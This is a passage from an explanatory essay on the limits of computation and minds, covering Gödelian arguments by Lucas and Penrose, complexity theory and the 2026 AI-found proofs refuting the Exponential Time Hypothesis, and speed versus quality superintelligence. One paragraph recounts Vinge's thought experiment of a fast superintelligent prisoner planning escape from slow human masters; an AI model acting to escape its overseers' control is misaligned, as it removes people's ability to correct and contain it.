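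Penrose (1996), replying to nine critics, called such an algorithm logically possible but far-fetched. He argued that it would have to settle questions beyond the reach of standard set theory, and that natural selection could hardly have produced it because those questions made no difference to the survival of early humans. He concluded that evolution had favoured a general, non-computable power of understanding. It is plausible that evolution favoured a general power of understanding, but this doesn't show that the power is non-computable. Reading and chess didn't affect the survival of early humans either, and a general ability that happens to extend to them could be computable.

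Penrose also argued that engineers must know the procedures by which they build a mathematical robot, even if the finished robot is too complex to understand. Developers of language models do know the training procedure. But they cannot conclude from it that a trained model produces only true statements, and no model does.

Feferman found several errors of logic in *Shadows of the Mind*. Penrose accepted the corrections, and both thought the argument survived them. Feferman's main objection was that mathematicians can have grounds for trusting a formal system without grasping some realm of objects it describes. For example, they can prove that if one system is consistent then so is another, and rely on whichever they find more convincing. He too found it extremely implausible that the mind is computational, but thought Penrose's argument did nothing to support that judgment.

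### Penrose's second argument

*Shadows of the Mind* also contains an argument that most of its reviewers missed. It does not require anyone to inspect F and find it sound. In outline:

1. A mathematician supposes that F captures all the methods of proof open to human mathematicians, including herself.
2. She knows that her methods are sound. So on this supposition F is sound, and so is F′, which is F with the supposition itself added as an axiom.
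3. A sound system is consistent, so on this supposition G(F′) is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove G(F′).
5. But she has just derived G(F′) from the supposition, and F′ should be able to prove whatever she can derive from it.
6. This is a contradiction, so F does not capture her methods, whatever system F is.

Chalmers rejected step 2, drawing on a suggestion from Daryl McCullough. He showed that a reasoner who is certain of her own consistency reaches a contradiction without assuming anything about F. His argument uses a sentence K that means "this reasoner does not believe K". She can work out that if she believed K, she would also believe that she believed it, and so would have contradictory beliefs. Since she is certain that her beliefs are consistent, she concludes that she does not believe K. But that is what K means, so she now believes K, and her beliefs are contradictory.

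This derivation assumes that the reasoner can do arithmetic, draw simple inferences and keep track of her own beliefs, but not that she is a machine. Certainty about one's own consistency therefore produces a contradiction by itself, so the contradiction Penrose found is no reason to reject the supposition about F.

Penrose replied that the contradiction disappears if the reasoner may certify only sentences of the form "this computation never stops". He imagined a reasoner that trusts itself and is always right about such sentences. K does not have the permitted form for this reasoner, so no contradiction arises. But no program could be that reasoner, because such a program would solve the halting problem. If mathematicians are machines, then "this machine never outputs K" has the permitted form, and the contradiction returns. Someone who thinks mathematicians are machines can therefore deny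 that mathematicians are certain of their own soundness, and the argument gives no independent reason to think they are certain of it.

Logicians have since tried to state the argument exactly. In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (2018), Peter Koellner found that it needs notions of truth and provability that apply to sentences containing those same notions. These easily lead to paradoxes, such as the sentence "this sentence is false". He developed a natural formal system for them, DTK, in which Penrose's argument fails. In *Penrose New Argument and Paradox*, Johannes Stern showed that no consistent theory can formalise the argument in a straightforward way. He found a theory in which Penrose's overall strategy leads to a sound argument, but he considered that argument implausible because it relies on what he called a pathological feature of the theory.

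### Gödel's own conclusion

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel drew the weaker conclusion that either the human mind infinitely surpasses every finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or some problems about whole-number solutions of equations are absolutely unsolvable, meaning that no human proof could settle them. Koellner's system DTK does prove this either-or statement.

The reasoning behind it is short. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, takes the claim that the mind is a machine to mean that an idealised human mind and some idealised machine would produce exactly the same mathematical results. If such a machine exists, and the results are all true, then the machine's Gödel sentence is true, but the idealised mind cannot prove it either. Logicians can translate that sentence into one about whole-number solutions of an equation. If no machine would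 produce the same results as the idealised mind, the first alternative holds.

According to both Lucas and the logician Roman Kossak, Gödel believed the first alternative, but his theorem doesn't show which alternative is true. The logician George Boolos, whom Feferman quotes, added that it isn't obvious what it means to call a mind a Turing machine. A real person proves a finite number of theorems in a lifetime, and an ordinary program could print them all. Lucas replied that the question is what a living person could do next. This fairly describes what he meant, but nobody can observe an idealised person who lives forever and makes no mistakes, so any claim about what that person could prove needs a separate argument.

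### Uncomputable physics

If people do something that no computer can simulate, brains must obey laws that no computer can simulate. Ordinary quantum mechanics does not provide such laws, because a program can calculate its predictions to any desired accuracy, although this may take a very long time. Penrose therefore looked for new physics in the process known as collapse. A particle can be in a superposition, a combination of several states, but a measurement collapses it to just one of them. The usual theory gives only the probability of each result.

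Penrose proposed that a superposition collapses by itself after roughly ħ/E, where ħ is a very small constant of quantum physics and E is the gravitational energy associated with the difference between the superposed states. A single atom would stay in superposition for millions of years, while an object weighing a kilogram would collapse almost instantly. He also proposed that the result of the collapse is neither random nor computable. With the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, he suggested that the process happens in microtubules, protein tubes that support cells and serve as tracks for transport inside them.

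Penrose acknowledged that the physical theory he needs has not been discovered, and that no direct experiment could show that nature is uncomputable. He expected uncomputability to be accepted in the same way as determinism. Physicists never directly observed that the world was deterministic, but they tested Newton's theory in other ways and accepted determinism as one of its consequences.

Supporters of the proposal point to a 2024 experiment by Sana Khan, Michael Wiest and colleagues, published in the journal eNeuro. The researchers injected male rats with either an inactive fluid or epothilone B, a drug that stabilises microtubules, at 0.75 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. They then gave the rats 4 per cent isoflurane, an anaesthetic gas, and measured how long each took to lose the reflex of turning itself upright. Rats given the drug took 69 seconds longer on average, a large difference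 of 1.9 standard deviations.

The experiment is some evidence that isoflurane works partly through microtubules. It does not show that quantum effects are involved, because a drug that stabilises microtubules could change how neurons behave through ordinary chemistry. Even if they were, a computer could simulate them unless they broke the known laws of physics. The longer time to unconsciousness is therefore compatible with brains being computable or not.

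To compute more than a Turing machine, a physical system would have to behave in a way that no program could predict. Randomness alone would not be enough, because a 1956 theorem shows that a machine with access to fair coin flips cannot reliably compute any function that an ordinary machine cannot. Users would also need a way to put arbitrary questions to the system, such as whether a given program stops, and to read the answers despite heat and other disturbances. If the answers were encoded in the infinitely many digits of some physical quantity, for instance, and noise blurred every digit after the twentieth, only the first twenty would be usable.

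Users would also need a reason to trust the answers, since an ordinary program could produce any finite list of correct answers by storing them in memory. That reason would have to come from a well-tested theory of how the system works, as Penrose recognised. To support his account of the mind, the system would also have to work in warm living tissue. Physicists know of nothing that meets these conditions.

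### Proofs by AI systems in 2026

Some of the claims in this dispute are about what machines achieve in practice, and they look much less plausible now than when they were made. Feferman wrote that mathematicians find proofs by combining trial, insight and inspiration, and that machines cannot share this understanding with us. Penrose did not believe that a computer-controlled robot could hold a fluent, intelligent-sounding conversation about mathematics.

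According to the newsletter Understanding AI, OpenAI announced in May 2026 that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. This was the first time a language model had settled a fairly well-known open problem. In September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The mathematicians Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on a rival proof, announced a stronger result on 20 November.

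On the same day, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Anthropic's language model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points where a certain function equals zero. These points help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean code and a four-page note instead of a conventional paper.

A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in a statement that the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed. (Mathlib is the main library of mathematics written in Lean.) According to Mint (2026), they used several independent programs to check every step. They also certified that the code states the hypothesis correctly, which checking the steps alone cannot establish because the steps could validly prove a different claim.

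Formal proofs show that two of the checkers cannot accept an incorrect proof. By Gödel's second theorem, nobody can prove that Lean's logic is consistent without assuming something beyond that logic. The certificate therefore depends on trusting some axioms, as any proof by a human mathematician does.

These results show that machines can produce deep proofs. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and that he was publishing before he had mastered the surrounding mathematics. But the proof was joint work, and people may be able to produce one alone. Mathematicians are also checking a 900-page draft proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who did not use AI. Expectations had been much lower, according to Understanding AI. The mathematician Terence Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

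None of this refutes Lucas or Penrose. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a sentence of the form "this computation never stops", the form that Penrose's argument is about. But the Lean code derives it from Lean's axioms, so a formal system can prove it, whereas the Gödelian argument is about a truth that the system cannot prove. Lucas allowed from the start that machines might surpass human mathematicians in every other respect. Whether the argument succeeds depends on its premises, mainly the premise that people can know that the relevant system is consistent.

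Mathematicians also want more from a proof than certainty. When Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer in 1976 to check the many cases in their proof of the four-colour theorem, critics complained that the proof did not help anyone understand why the theorem is true. Critics could make the same complaint about the Riemann proof. Tao had said in March that mathematicians prize the problem partly because they expect its solution to require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Understanding AI reported in November that the proof is so long and rough that nobody can yet say whether it contains such ideas.

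## Problems that can be solved but take too long

Turing's and Gödel's theorems take no account of time. A procedure that needs a trillion years is as much an algorithm as long division. For everyday tasks such as planning deliveries or drawing up a school timetable, an algorithm is easy to find, because a computer can go through every possible plan and keep the best one. But there are usually far too many plans to check in a reasonable time. Limits of this kind affect real machines much more often than undecidability does, but they are harder to prove.

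### Polynomial and exponential growth

Suppose a task depends on 100 yes-or-no choices and a computer tries a billion combinations a second. There are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, so trying them all takes about 4 × 10¹³ years, nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe. A computer a million times faster would still need 40 million years. Given the original 4 × 10¹³ years, it could handle 120 choices instead of 100, because each extra choice doubles the work and twenty doublings multiply it by about a million.

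Other algorithms slow down much less as the input grows. The following table compares an algorithm that takes n³ steps on an input of size n with one that takes 2ⁿ steps, both at a billion steps a second.

| n | n³ steps | 2ⁿ steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 8 millionths of a second | 1 thousandth of a second |
| 50 | 0.1 thousandths of a second | 13 days |
| 100 | 1 thousandth of a second | 4 × 10¹³ years |
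| 200 | 8 thousandths of a second | 5 × 10⁴³ years |

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. On a machine a million times faster, an n³ algorithm could handle inputs a hundred times as large in the same time. Computer scientists usually call a problem intractable if no polynomial-time algorithm solves it, but this is a rough guide to what is practical. An algorithm that takes n⁵⁰ steps runs in polynomial time but is too slow to be useful, while one that takes 1.0001ⁿ steps is exponential but needs only about 22,000 steps when n is 100,000.

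### Satisfiability, P and NP

The standard example of a problem that seems intractable is satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of making a logical formula true. The formula is a list of clauses that must all be true, and each clause joins variables or their negations with "or". In 3-SAT, each clause has at most three variables. For example, the clauses "a or b", "not a or c" and "not b or not c" are all true if a and c are true and b is false.

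Checking that answer is quick, even for a formula with a million variables, but finding it may be much harder. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. For SAT, the proof is a list of values for the variables. Every problem in P is also in NP, but nobody knows whether every problem in NP is in P.

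SAT and 3-SAT are NP-complete, which means they are in NP and a program can translate any problem in NP into either one in polynomial time. A fast algorithm for 3-SAT would therefore give fast algorithms for thousands of other problems in scheduling, routing and design. The difficulty starts at three variables per clause. The mathematician John D. Cook (2026) notes in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* that a polynomial-time algorithm exists for clauses of two.

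In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, Kurt Gödel asked how quickly a machine could find out whether a statement has a proof of a given length. In modern terms, this problem is in NP. Gödel wrote that if the time grew only in proportion to the length or its square, machines could take over mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions. His incompleteness theorem would still hold, but mathematicians would have little reason to care about unprovable statements if a machine could quickly find every proof short enough to read.

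### Aaronson's argument

Most philosophers who write about computers have asked what is computable and left running time to engineers. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Scott Aaronson objected that some differences in running time are so large that they are also differences in kind. He granted that the difference between ten seconds and twenty has no philosophical importance, but he compared the gaps that complexity theory studies to the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book.

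When Aaronson was writing, the largest known prime number was 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1. The phrase "the first prime larger than that" also describes exactly one number, and a simple algorithm would eventually find it, yet nobody would claim to know it. Aaronson suggested that this is because mathematicians have a fast method for writing out the digits of the first number but not the second. If he is right, what someone knows depends partly on what they can work out in a reasonable time.

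He applied the same idea to machine intelligence. A large enough table of stored replies could supply a machine's side of any conversation of limited length, so computability alone doesn't prevent a machine from talking like a person. Anyone who thinks a machine can't do this has to argue that every program capable of it would be too big or too slow.

Slow and fast universal machines are equivalent in that they compute the same functions, but if the only known method for a problem takes 2ⁿ steps, neither can solve it in a practical amount of time at 200 variables. A faster machine helps very little with exponential growth, but a better algorithm can help enormously. This fits McCarthy's view that programs lacked mechanisms, as long as a better algorithm exists.

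### Easy instances and approximate answers

Even if SAT has no fast general algorithm, most formulas that people care about may be easy to solve. A modern SAT solver gives one variable a value, computes which other values that choice forces, and continues until it reaches a solution or a contradiction. After a contradiction, it identifies the choices responsible and adds a clause that prevents it from trying that combination again. Engineers use such solvers in chip design, on formulas with more than a million variables.

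Mathematicians also use SAT solvers. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used one to find out whether you can colour the whole numbers from 1 to n red and blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. They showed that this is possible up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. The computation took only about two days on 800 processors, although there are 2⁷⁸²⁵ ways to colour the numbers. Solvers can still fail on much smaller formulas, such as random 3-SAT formulas with a thousand variables and about 4.26 clauses per variable, the ratio above which most such formulas are unsatisfiable.

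In many tasks a good answer is nearly as useful as the best one. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* recounts how, on 18 March 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden that was 855,597 units long. By June, researchers had proved that no route could be shorter than 855,528 units, so his was within 0.01 per cent of the best. Proving that it was the best took until May 2004 and the equivalent of about 85 years on a single computer, and a delivery company would have had no reason to wait for that proof.

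People face these limits too. McCarthy's point about SAT also applies to route planning. People find decent routes by eye, but nobody can reliably find the shortest route through thousands of places. To use complexity to argue against machine intelligence, a critic would have to find a task where people reliably succeed on the hard instances.

Intractability matters when someone chooses the problem instances to be hard. A good cipher is designed so that an attacker without the key has no method much better than trying keys one by one, and a cipher with 128-bit keys has 2¹²⁸ of them. If the design succeeds, even a machine far more intelligent than any person couldn't decrypt the messages without the key, though it might trick somebody into revealing it.

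### Quantum computers

A quantum computer can hold a combination of many candidate answers, but measuring it yields only one of them, so it doesn't simply try every answer at once. Quantum algorithms have to make the wrong answers largely cancel out before the measurement.

In 1996 Lov Grover found a way for a quantum computer to search N possibilities in roughly √N steps. For a formula with 100 variables, this means about 2⁵⁰ steps instead of 2¹⁰⁰, or 13 days instead of 4 × 10¹³ years at a billion steps a second (real quantum computers are much slower). But a formula with 200 variables would still take about 2¹⁰⁰ steps. Charles Bennett and three colleagues proved that no quantum algorithm can do substantially better if all it can do is test candidates. An algorithm that exploited the structure of the formula might, but nobody has found a quantum algorithm that solves an NP-complete problem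 in polynomial time.

Some problems have a structure that quantum computers can use to solve them quickly. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a quantum computer could find the prime factors of a number in polynomial time, which would break some widely used encryption. Most researchers doubt that factoring is NP-complete, so Shor's algorithm is little help with SAT. Ordinary computers can simulate quantum computers, so quantum computers can't solve undecidable problems either. A brain that worked as a quantum computer would have the same advantages and limits.

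### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Nobody has proved that 3-SAT takes exponential time, but many researchers have assumed for 27 years that it does. This assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP, because an algorithm can be too slow to be polynomial and still be much faster than exponential.

Cook mentions a 1985 algorithm by Monien and Speckenmeyer that is faster than trying every possibility, taking roughly 1.618ⁿ steps. At a billion steps a second, and ignoring smaller factors, it cuts the time for 100 variables from 4 × 10¹³ years to about 25,000 years. Later algorithms reduced the base to about 1.31, which cuts the time to minutes, a far greater gain than a machine a million times faster would give. But 300 variables would still take more than 10¹⁸ years.

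In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed a limit to this progress. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is that, for some constant ε above zero, no algorithm solves every 3-SAT formula with n variables in 2^(εn) steps. If they are right, the base can't get arbitrarily close to 1.

Researchers used ETH to argue that other problems are hard. Suppose a program can quickly translate any 3-SAT formula into a question about a network that is not much larger than the formula. A sufficiently fast algorithm for the network question would then solve 3-SAT faster than ETH allows, so if ETH is true, no such algorithm exists. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's count, more than 800 papers assume ETH or something stronger. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* reports that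 Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, estimated that about 50 of his own papers could become irrelevant or need re-examination if ETH is false.

### The refutations of October 2026

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of its AI models had refuted the exponential time hypothesis. Both models had found their proofs on 16 October. Anthropic reported that its model had produced 14 million tokens (words or word fragments) with no human input.

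Both papers describe an algorithm that counts the settings that satisfy a formula, which is at least as hard as finding whether any exist. For 3-SAT, the number of steps is 2 raised to a power that is at most a constant times n × log log n ÷ √log n. Without the constant, this power is about 0.71n for a million variables and 0.36n for 10¹⁰⁰ variables (using natural logarithms). Whatever the constant, the fraction multiplying n falls towards zero as n grows, so it eventually drops below any positive ε, whereas ETH requires some positive ε for which this never happens.

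*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains the basic idea of OpenAI's method by starting with formulas that split. If 100 variables fall into two groups of 50, and no clause mentions variables from both, a program can count the solutions for each group separately and multiply the results. That takes 2 × 2⁵⁰ trials instead of 2¹⁰⁰. Hard formulas don't split like this, so OpenAI's method distorts the formula until it does, and then calculates backwards to the original.

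Dias and Lima give an example with the clauses "a or b" and "b or c". Five of the eight settings satisfy both, namely the four with b true and the one with b false and the others true. Here is how the method finds the number five:

1. Write true as 1 and false as 0, and turn each clause into arithmetic. "b or c" becomes 1 − (1 − b)(1 − c), which is 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. Multiplying the values of the two clauses, and adding up the results over all eight settings, gives 5.
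2. In the second clause only, replace b with (1 − T)b + Tc, where T is an adjustable number. The total is now 5 − 2T. If T is 0, the formula is the original one.
3. Set T to 1. The second clause becomes "c or c", so the two clauses no longer share a variable. The first has three solutions and the second has one, and the total is 3 × 1 = 3.
4. The total changes along a straight line with slope −2. Going back from T = 1 to T = 0 therefore raises it from 3 to 5, which is the answer.

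A large formula produces a curve instead of a straight line, so the algorithm needs the curve's height at several values of T, along with its slope, the rate at which the slope changes, and so on. If the formula is hard, no single value of T removes every link between the groups. To handle the remaining links, the algorithm lets each group depend on summaries of the other groups, such as how many of their variables are true, and tries every possible combination of summaries.

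Smaller groups require more summaries, and using fewer values of T requires computing more rates of change at each one. The difficult part of the proof is a construction that keeps all this work well below 2ⁿ for large enough n. An appendix to OpenAI's paper gives a different method with a slightly faster running time.

### Checking the proofs

Both companies published proofs in Lean, but the checked theorems differ somewhat from the papers. According to Novaknown, OpenAI's Lean proof establishes a slightly slower running time than the paper, with (log log n)² in place of log log n, which is still enough to refute ETH. Anthropic's Lean proof covers its main theorem. Both proofs count steps on a theoretical model of a computer. On 6 November, an independent researcher, Carlos Toledo, reported that he had connected the proofs to a model of an ordinary computer. His work used modified copies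 of the companies' files, AI agents wrote much of it, and some steps are in prose rather than Lean.

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the Lean code for the Riemann hypothesis states the right theorem, but nobody has done the same for ETH. A volunteer, Totó Busnello, read the formal statements from both companies but did not compare them with the papers. Anthropic acknowledged that AI models had made that comparison for its own proof.

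OpenAI recruited Ryan Williams of MIT to examine its result, and he brought in Impagliazzo and Paturi. They took no payment, signed no secrecy agreement and asked OpenAI for all its raw data. The company agreed to publish the data and pay for a conference, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. The day before the announcement, a panel of mathematicians had advised against such arrangements. It argued that when companies choose who sees results first, access becomes unequal and the companies benefit from the reviewers' reputations, as SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* reports. The three reviewers warned that their involvement did not certify the result.

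Their reactions in an AFP interview published by The Standard were mixed. Paturi was surprised, but expected the research built on ETH to survive in some form. Impagliazzo would have preferred a human discoverer who could explain the thinking behind the proof. Williams felt vindicated. In the slides for an earlier talk, *On the Strong Exponential*, he had called his disbelief in a stronger version of the hypothesis "the minority opinion". The stronger version implies ETH, so refuting ETH also refutes that version.

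As of 28 November, the reviewers had issued no report and set no date for one, and Novaknown found nobody who had confirmed either company's proof. In early December, Eurasia Review still described the examination as under way. Caution is reasonable, since László Babai's algorithm for comparing networks had been public for 14 months before Harald Helfgott found a serious error in it, which Babai repaired within days. Other specialists have stopped waiting for the review. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, for example, hadn't verified the proof but thought it safe to assume that ETH was "toast".

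The best reason to agree with him may be a simpler, 18-page refutation that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted in late November and describe as elementary and self-contained. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, quotes them as saying that the main ideas are their own, although they used ChatGPT extensively to study the problem and explore possible proofs. Experts can read 18 pages much more easily than the companies' papers. Together with the Lean proofs, the refutation makes it unlikely that ETH will survive, though a published verdict from independent readers would still be useful.

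### Why the algorithm is useless in practice

The running time contains an unspecified constant. Dias and Lima calculated how large a formula must be before OpenAI's general bound beats trying every setting, and the answer depends heavily on that constant. If the constant is 2, the formula must have more than about 10³² variables. If it is 3, the threshold is 10¹²⁶, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe, and if it is 10, the threshold is 10³⁵¹⁷.

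They then worked out actual constants from the proof in the appendix, for formulas with at most a few clauses per variable. The proof guarantees an advantage only if the number of variables and clauses is itself more than a billion binary digits long. Anthropic's approach has a similar problem. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) finds that a family of variants gains nothing on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, in a simplified model of the computation they require. Someone may find a better algorithm, and Impagliazzo thinks future extensions might require stronger encryption, but these algorithms would not improve existing SAT solvers.

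The result also leaves P versus NP open, because the new running time still grows faster than every polynomial. Much of the research that relied on ETH needs only a small change. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing ETH with a weaker hypothesis that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt published in 1990. It implies that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2 to the power nᶜ steps for any fixed c below 1, such as 0.99. The new algorithms don't contradict this, because their exponent is larger than nᶜ when n is large.

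One example is finding a round trip that visits every point once in a network of n points drawn without crossings. Under ETH, the exponent in the running time must grow at least as fast as √n, or n⁰·⁵. Under the older hypothesis, it can't be as small as n⁰·⁴⁹. Brunner and colleagues prove that many other limits also hold under the older hypothesis, though they are slightly weaker.

### Proved limits and assumed limits

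Some limits no longer hold. The Cluster Editing problem is to split a network into separate groups by adding or removing at most k links, so that every two points in the same group are linked and points in different groups are not. Researchers had shown that, if ETH is true, no algorithm can solve this in time that grows more slowly than exponentially in k. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) gives such an algorithm, based on the new results for 3-SAT. The earlier proof was correct, but its conclusion depended on ETH, which appears to be false.

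Turing's halting theorem can't fail in this way, because it assumes nothing about undiscovered algorithms. A new algorithm could undermine any conclusion drawn from ETH or P ≠ NP, including arguments that learning general intelligence from data is intractable, when they rest on an assumption of this kind. Other assumptions about running time are also in doubt. One was that finding three numbers in a list of n that add up to zero takes about n² steps. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) reports that researchers announced in the same month that this is false as well.

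Researchers have proved a few lower bounds on computing time by adding a step limit to Turing's argument. Suppose a program D takes the text of a program P, with n characters, runs P on that text for at most 2ⁿ steps, and then gives the opposite of P's answer. Any program that always finishes well within 2ⁿ steps gives a different answer from D when run on its own text, so no such program can compute what D computes. In 1981, Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein used a theorem of this kind to prove that working out whether a player can force a win at chess, on boards of any size, takes exponential time. Chess programs still beat every human player because they play on a board of one size and only need to choose better moves than their opponents.

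Until recently, mathematicians couldn't prove that any problem in NP requires a circuit (a network of logic gates) whose size grows faster than in direct proportion to the input. An OpenAI paper of 24 November about multiplying matrices may have changed that. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, Williams and Or Zamir noticed that the paper contains a slightly larger lower bound for finding duplicates in a list, though nobody has fully verified it.

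A day earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic had published proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a version of P ≠ NP for calculating polynomials. The proofs don't settle P ≠ NP itself, but according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*, Aaronson wrote in response to the series of results that, for the first time, he felt a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far away. Such a proof would show that every algorithm for SAT is slow on some formulas, but engineers could still solve the million-variable formulas they already solve.

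## What running the same mind faster would change

Extra speed doesn't help a program that searches only among wrong answers. Mind Matters' *For Computers, Smart Is Not the Same Thing as Fast* gives the example of two computers solving x + 2 = 5. One is the world's fastest supercomputer, but its program tries only negative numbers, so it will never find the answer. The other is a pocket calculator that tries 0, 1, 2 and so on, and finds the answer on its fourth attempt.

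If an engineer could run a mind as a program and change only its speed, the faster mind would have the same thoughts in the same order, but sooner, provided it had the same experiences at the same points in its own time. Whether that would make it more intelligent depends on what the slower mind could have achieved with more time.

### Vinge's dog

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed. He asked whether "a thousand years of doggy living" would add up to any human insight, and clearly expected that it would not. At a thousand times normal speed, those thousand years would take one year.

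Vinge discussed whether people could keep a superintelligent machine locked up by asking readers to imagine being held by masters who think a million times more slowly than their prisoners. A prisoner could spend a year planning an escape while about half a minute passed for the masters. Vinge called this advantage "weak superhumanity", because the prisoner is an ordinary person with a great deal of time. "Strong superhumanity" would require a better kind of mind. He admitted that it was hard to say what such a mind would be like, but suggested that the difference would be profound, since a dog's mind might never reach human insight however fast it ran.

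### Speed and quality

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar distinction in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A quality superintelligence does intellectual work that people can't do in practice, though it may be no faster than people at work they can do. *Superintelligence 5*, a summary of the chapter for an online reading group, explains quality superintelligence by comparing people with other animals, and people who have a certain mental ability with people who lack it.

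Bostrom's simplest example of a speed superintelligence is a whole brain emulation, a program that reproduces how a brain works, running on fast hardware. In a passage that Milan (2024) quotes in *On the potential of superfast minds*, an emulation 10,000 times faster than a brain reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it does a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day (a millionth of a thousand years is about 8 hours 46 minutes).

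Bostrom also imagines a friend dropping a teacup, which the faster mind watches fall for several hours. In that time it could order a new cup, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. (At 10,000 times normal speed, a one-metre fall would seem to last only about an hour and a quarter.)

People can already do all of these things, given long enough. The emulation writes a good thesis only if the person it copies could have written one. On problems where the work grows exponentially with the size of the problem, even a million-fold increase in speed would make little difference.

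Bostrom thought that speed and quality might each eventually lead to the other. A fast mind could work out how to build a better one, and a better mind could work out how to make faster hardware. But this applies only to a mind that can already do such research, which a dog's mind can't.

### The universality argument

The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the theory of quantum computing, denies that any mind could be to people as people are to dogs. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he argues from the equivalence of universal machines. He holds that all thinking is computation and that the human brain is universal. He concludes that a person can think anything an artificial mind can, apart from limits of speed and memory, which people can use technology to overcome.

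Deutsch had used this argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) against the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had speculated that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replied, in a passage included in *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, that if human brains lack only speed or memory, computers can supply more, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If brains lack something else, Deutsch thinks Rees is claiming that part of the world has no explanation, and so is appealing to the supernatural.

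Universal hardware may not be enough to understand quantum theory, because an ape's brain may be universal too. In *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Deutsch guessed that an ape could have a fully human intellect if somebody rewired its neurons to run the program of a human mind. If he is right, an ape has the hardware but lacks the program, and running its own program faster wouldn't provide it.

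Deutsch gave a similar account of dogs. A dog stuck in a bush can only shake itself until it comes free, because it has no concept of temporarily making things worse to get out. He did not think the missing idea was especially complicated. Evolution hasn't put it into the dog's program, so a dog that thought a thousand times faster would still only shake itself.

Deutsch and Vinge therefore agree about the dog but disagree about people. Deutsch believes that the human program is universal as well as the hardware, meaning that people can create any explanation that any mind can. This doesn't follow from Turing's work, because a universal machine runs whatever program is on its tape, but somebody has to put the program there. No theorem guarantees that people will think of every explanation, or recognise one when they see it.

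A theory that no person could grasp wouldn't have to be supernatural either. No dog understands eclipses, yet eclipses have an ordinary explanation, and such a theory might be equally ordinary to some other mind. Deutsch told Patel that anyone who calls something impossible should explain why, as Turing did for the halting problem. This demand is reasonable, but it also applies to the claim that people can understand everything.

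### Pencil and paper

Even if the human program is universal, speed and memory can severely limit what it does in practice. A language model with 100 billion parameters does roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions for each word fragment it produces. A person doing one operation a second by hand, without stopping, would need more than 6,000 years per fragment. Deutsch acknowledged that people couldn't solve some route-planning problems within the age of the universe. He regards such limits as less fundamental than a limit on what a mind can compute at all. Aaronson, however, argued that a large enough gap in running time is a difference in kind.

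Deutsch's remedy is to give people faster computers, but someone who reads an answer off a screen may not understand it. One reader of the extracts from his book objected that the understanding then belongs to the person and the computer together. The reader accepted that engineers might slowly extend a human brain until its owner could understand anything. But that future person might be unable to explain what they understood to their earlier self, just as the reader couldn't have explained semiconductor physics to their kindergarten self. On this view, the universality argument is about what people could become, and leaves open how much they can understand as they are.

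Prehistory suggests that time and a human brain are not enough for progress. By Deutsch's own account, people who were already capable of creative thought lived through hundreds of thousands of years of near stasis. He blames cultures that suppressed every new idea, though this is hard to confirm. Whatever the cause, a human mind that experienced a thousand years in a working day might make just as little progress. Vinge suspected that a mind of fixed capacity would, after a few thousand years, resemble "a repeating tape loop".

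### Differences of degree and kind

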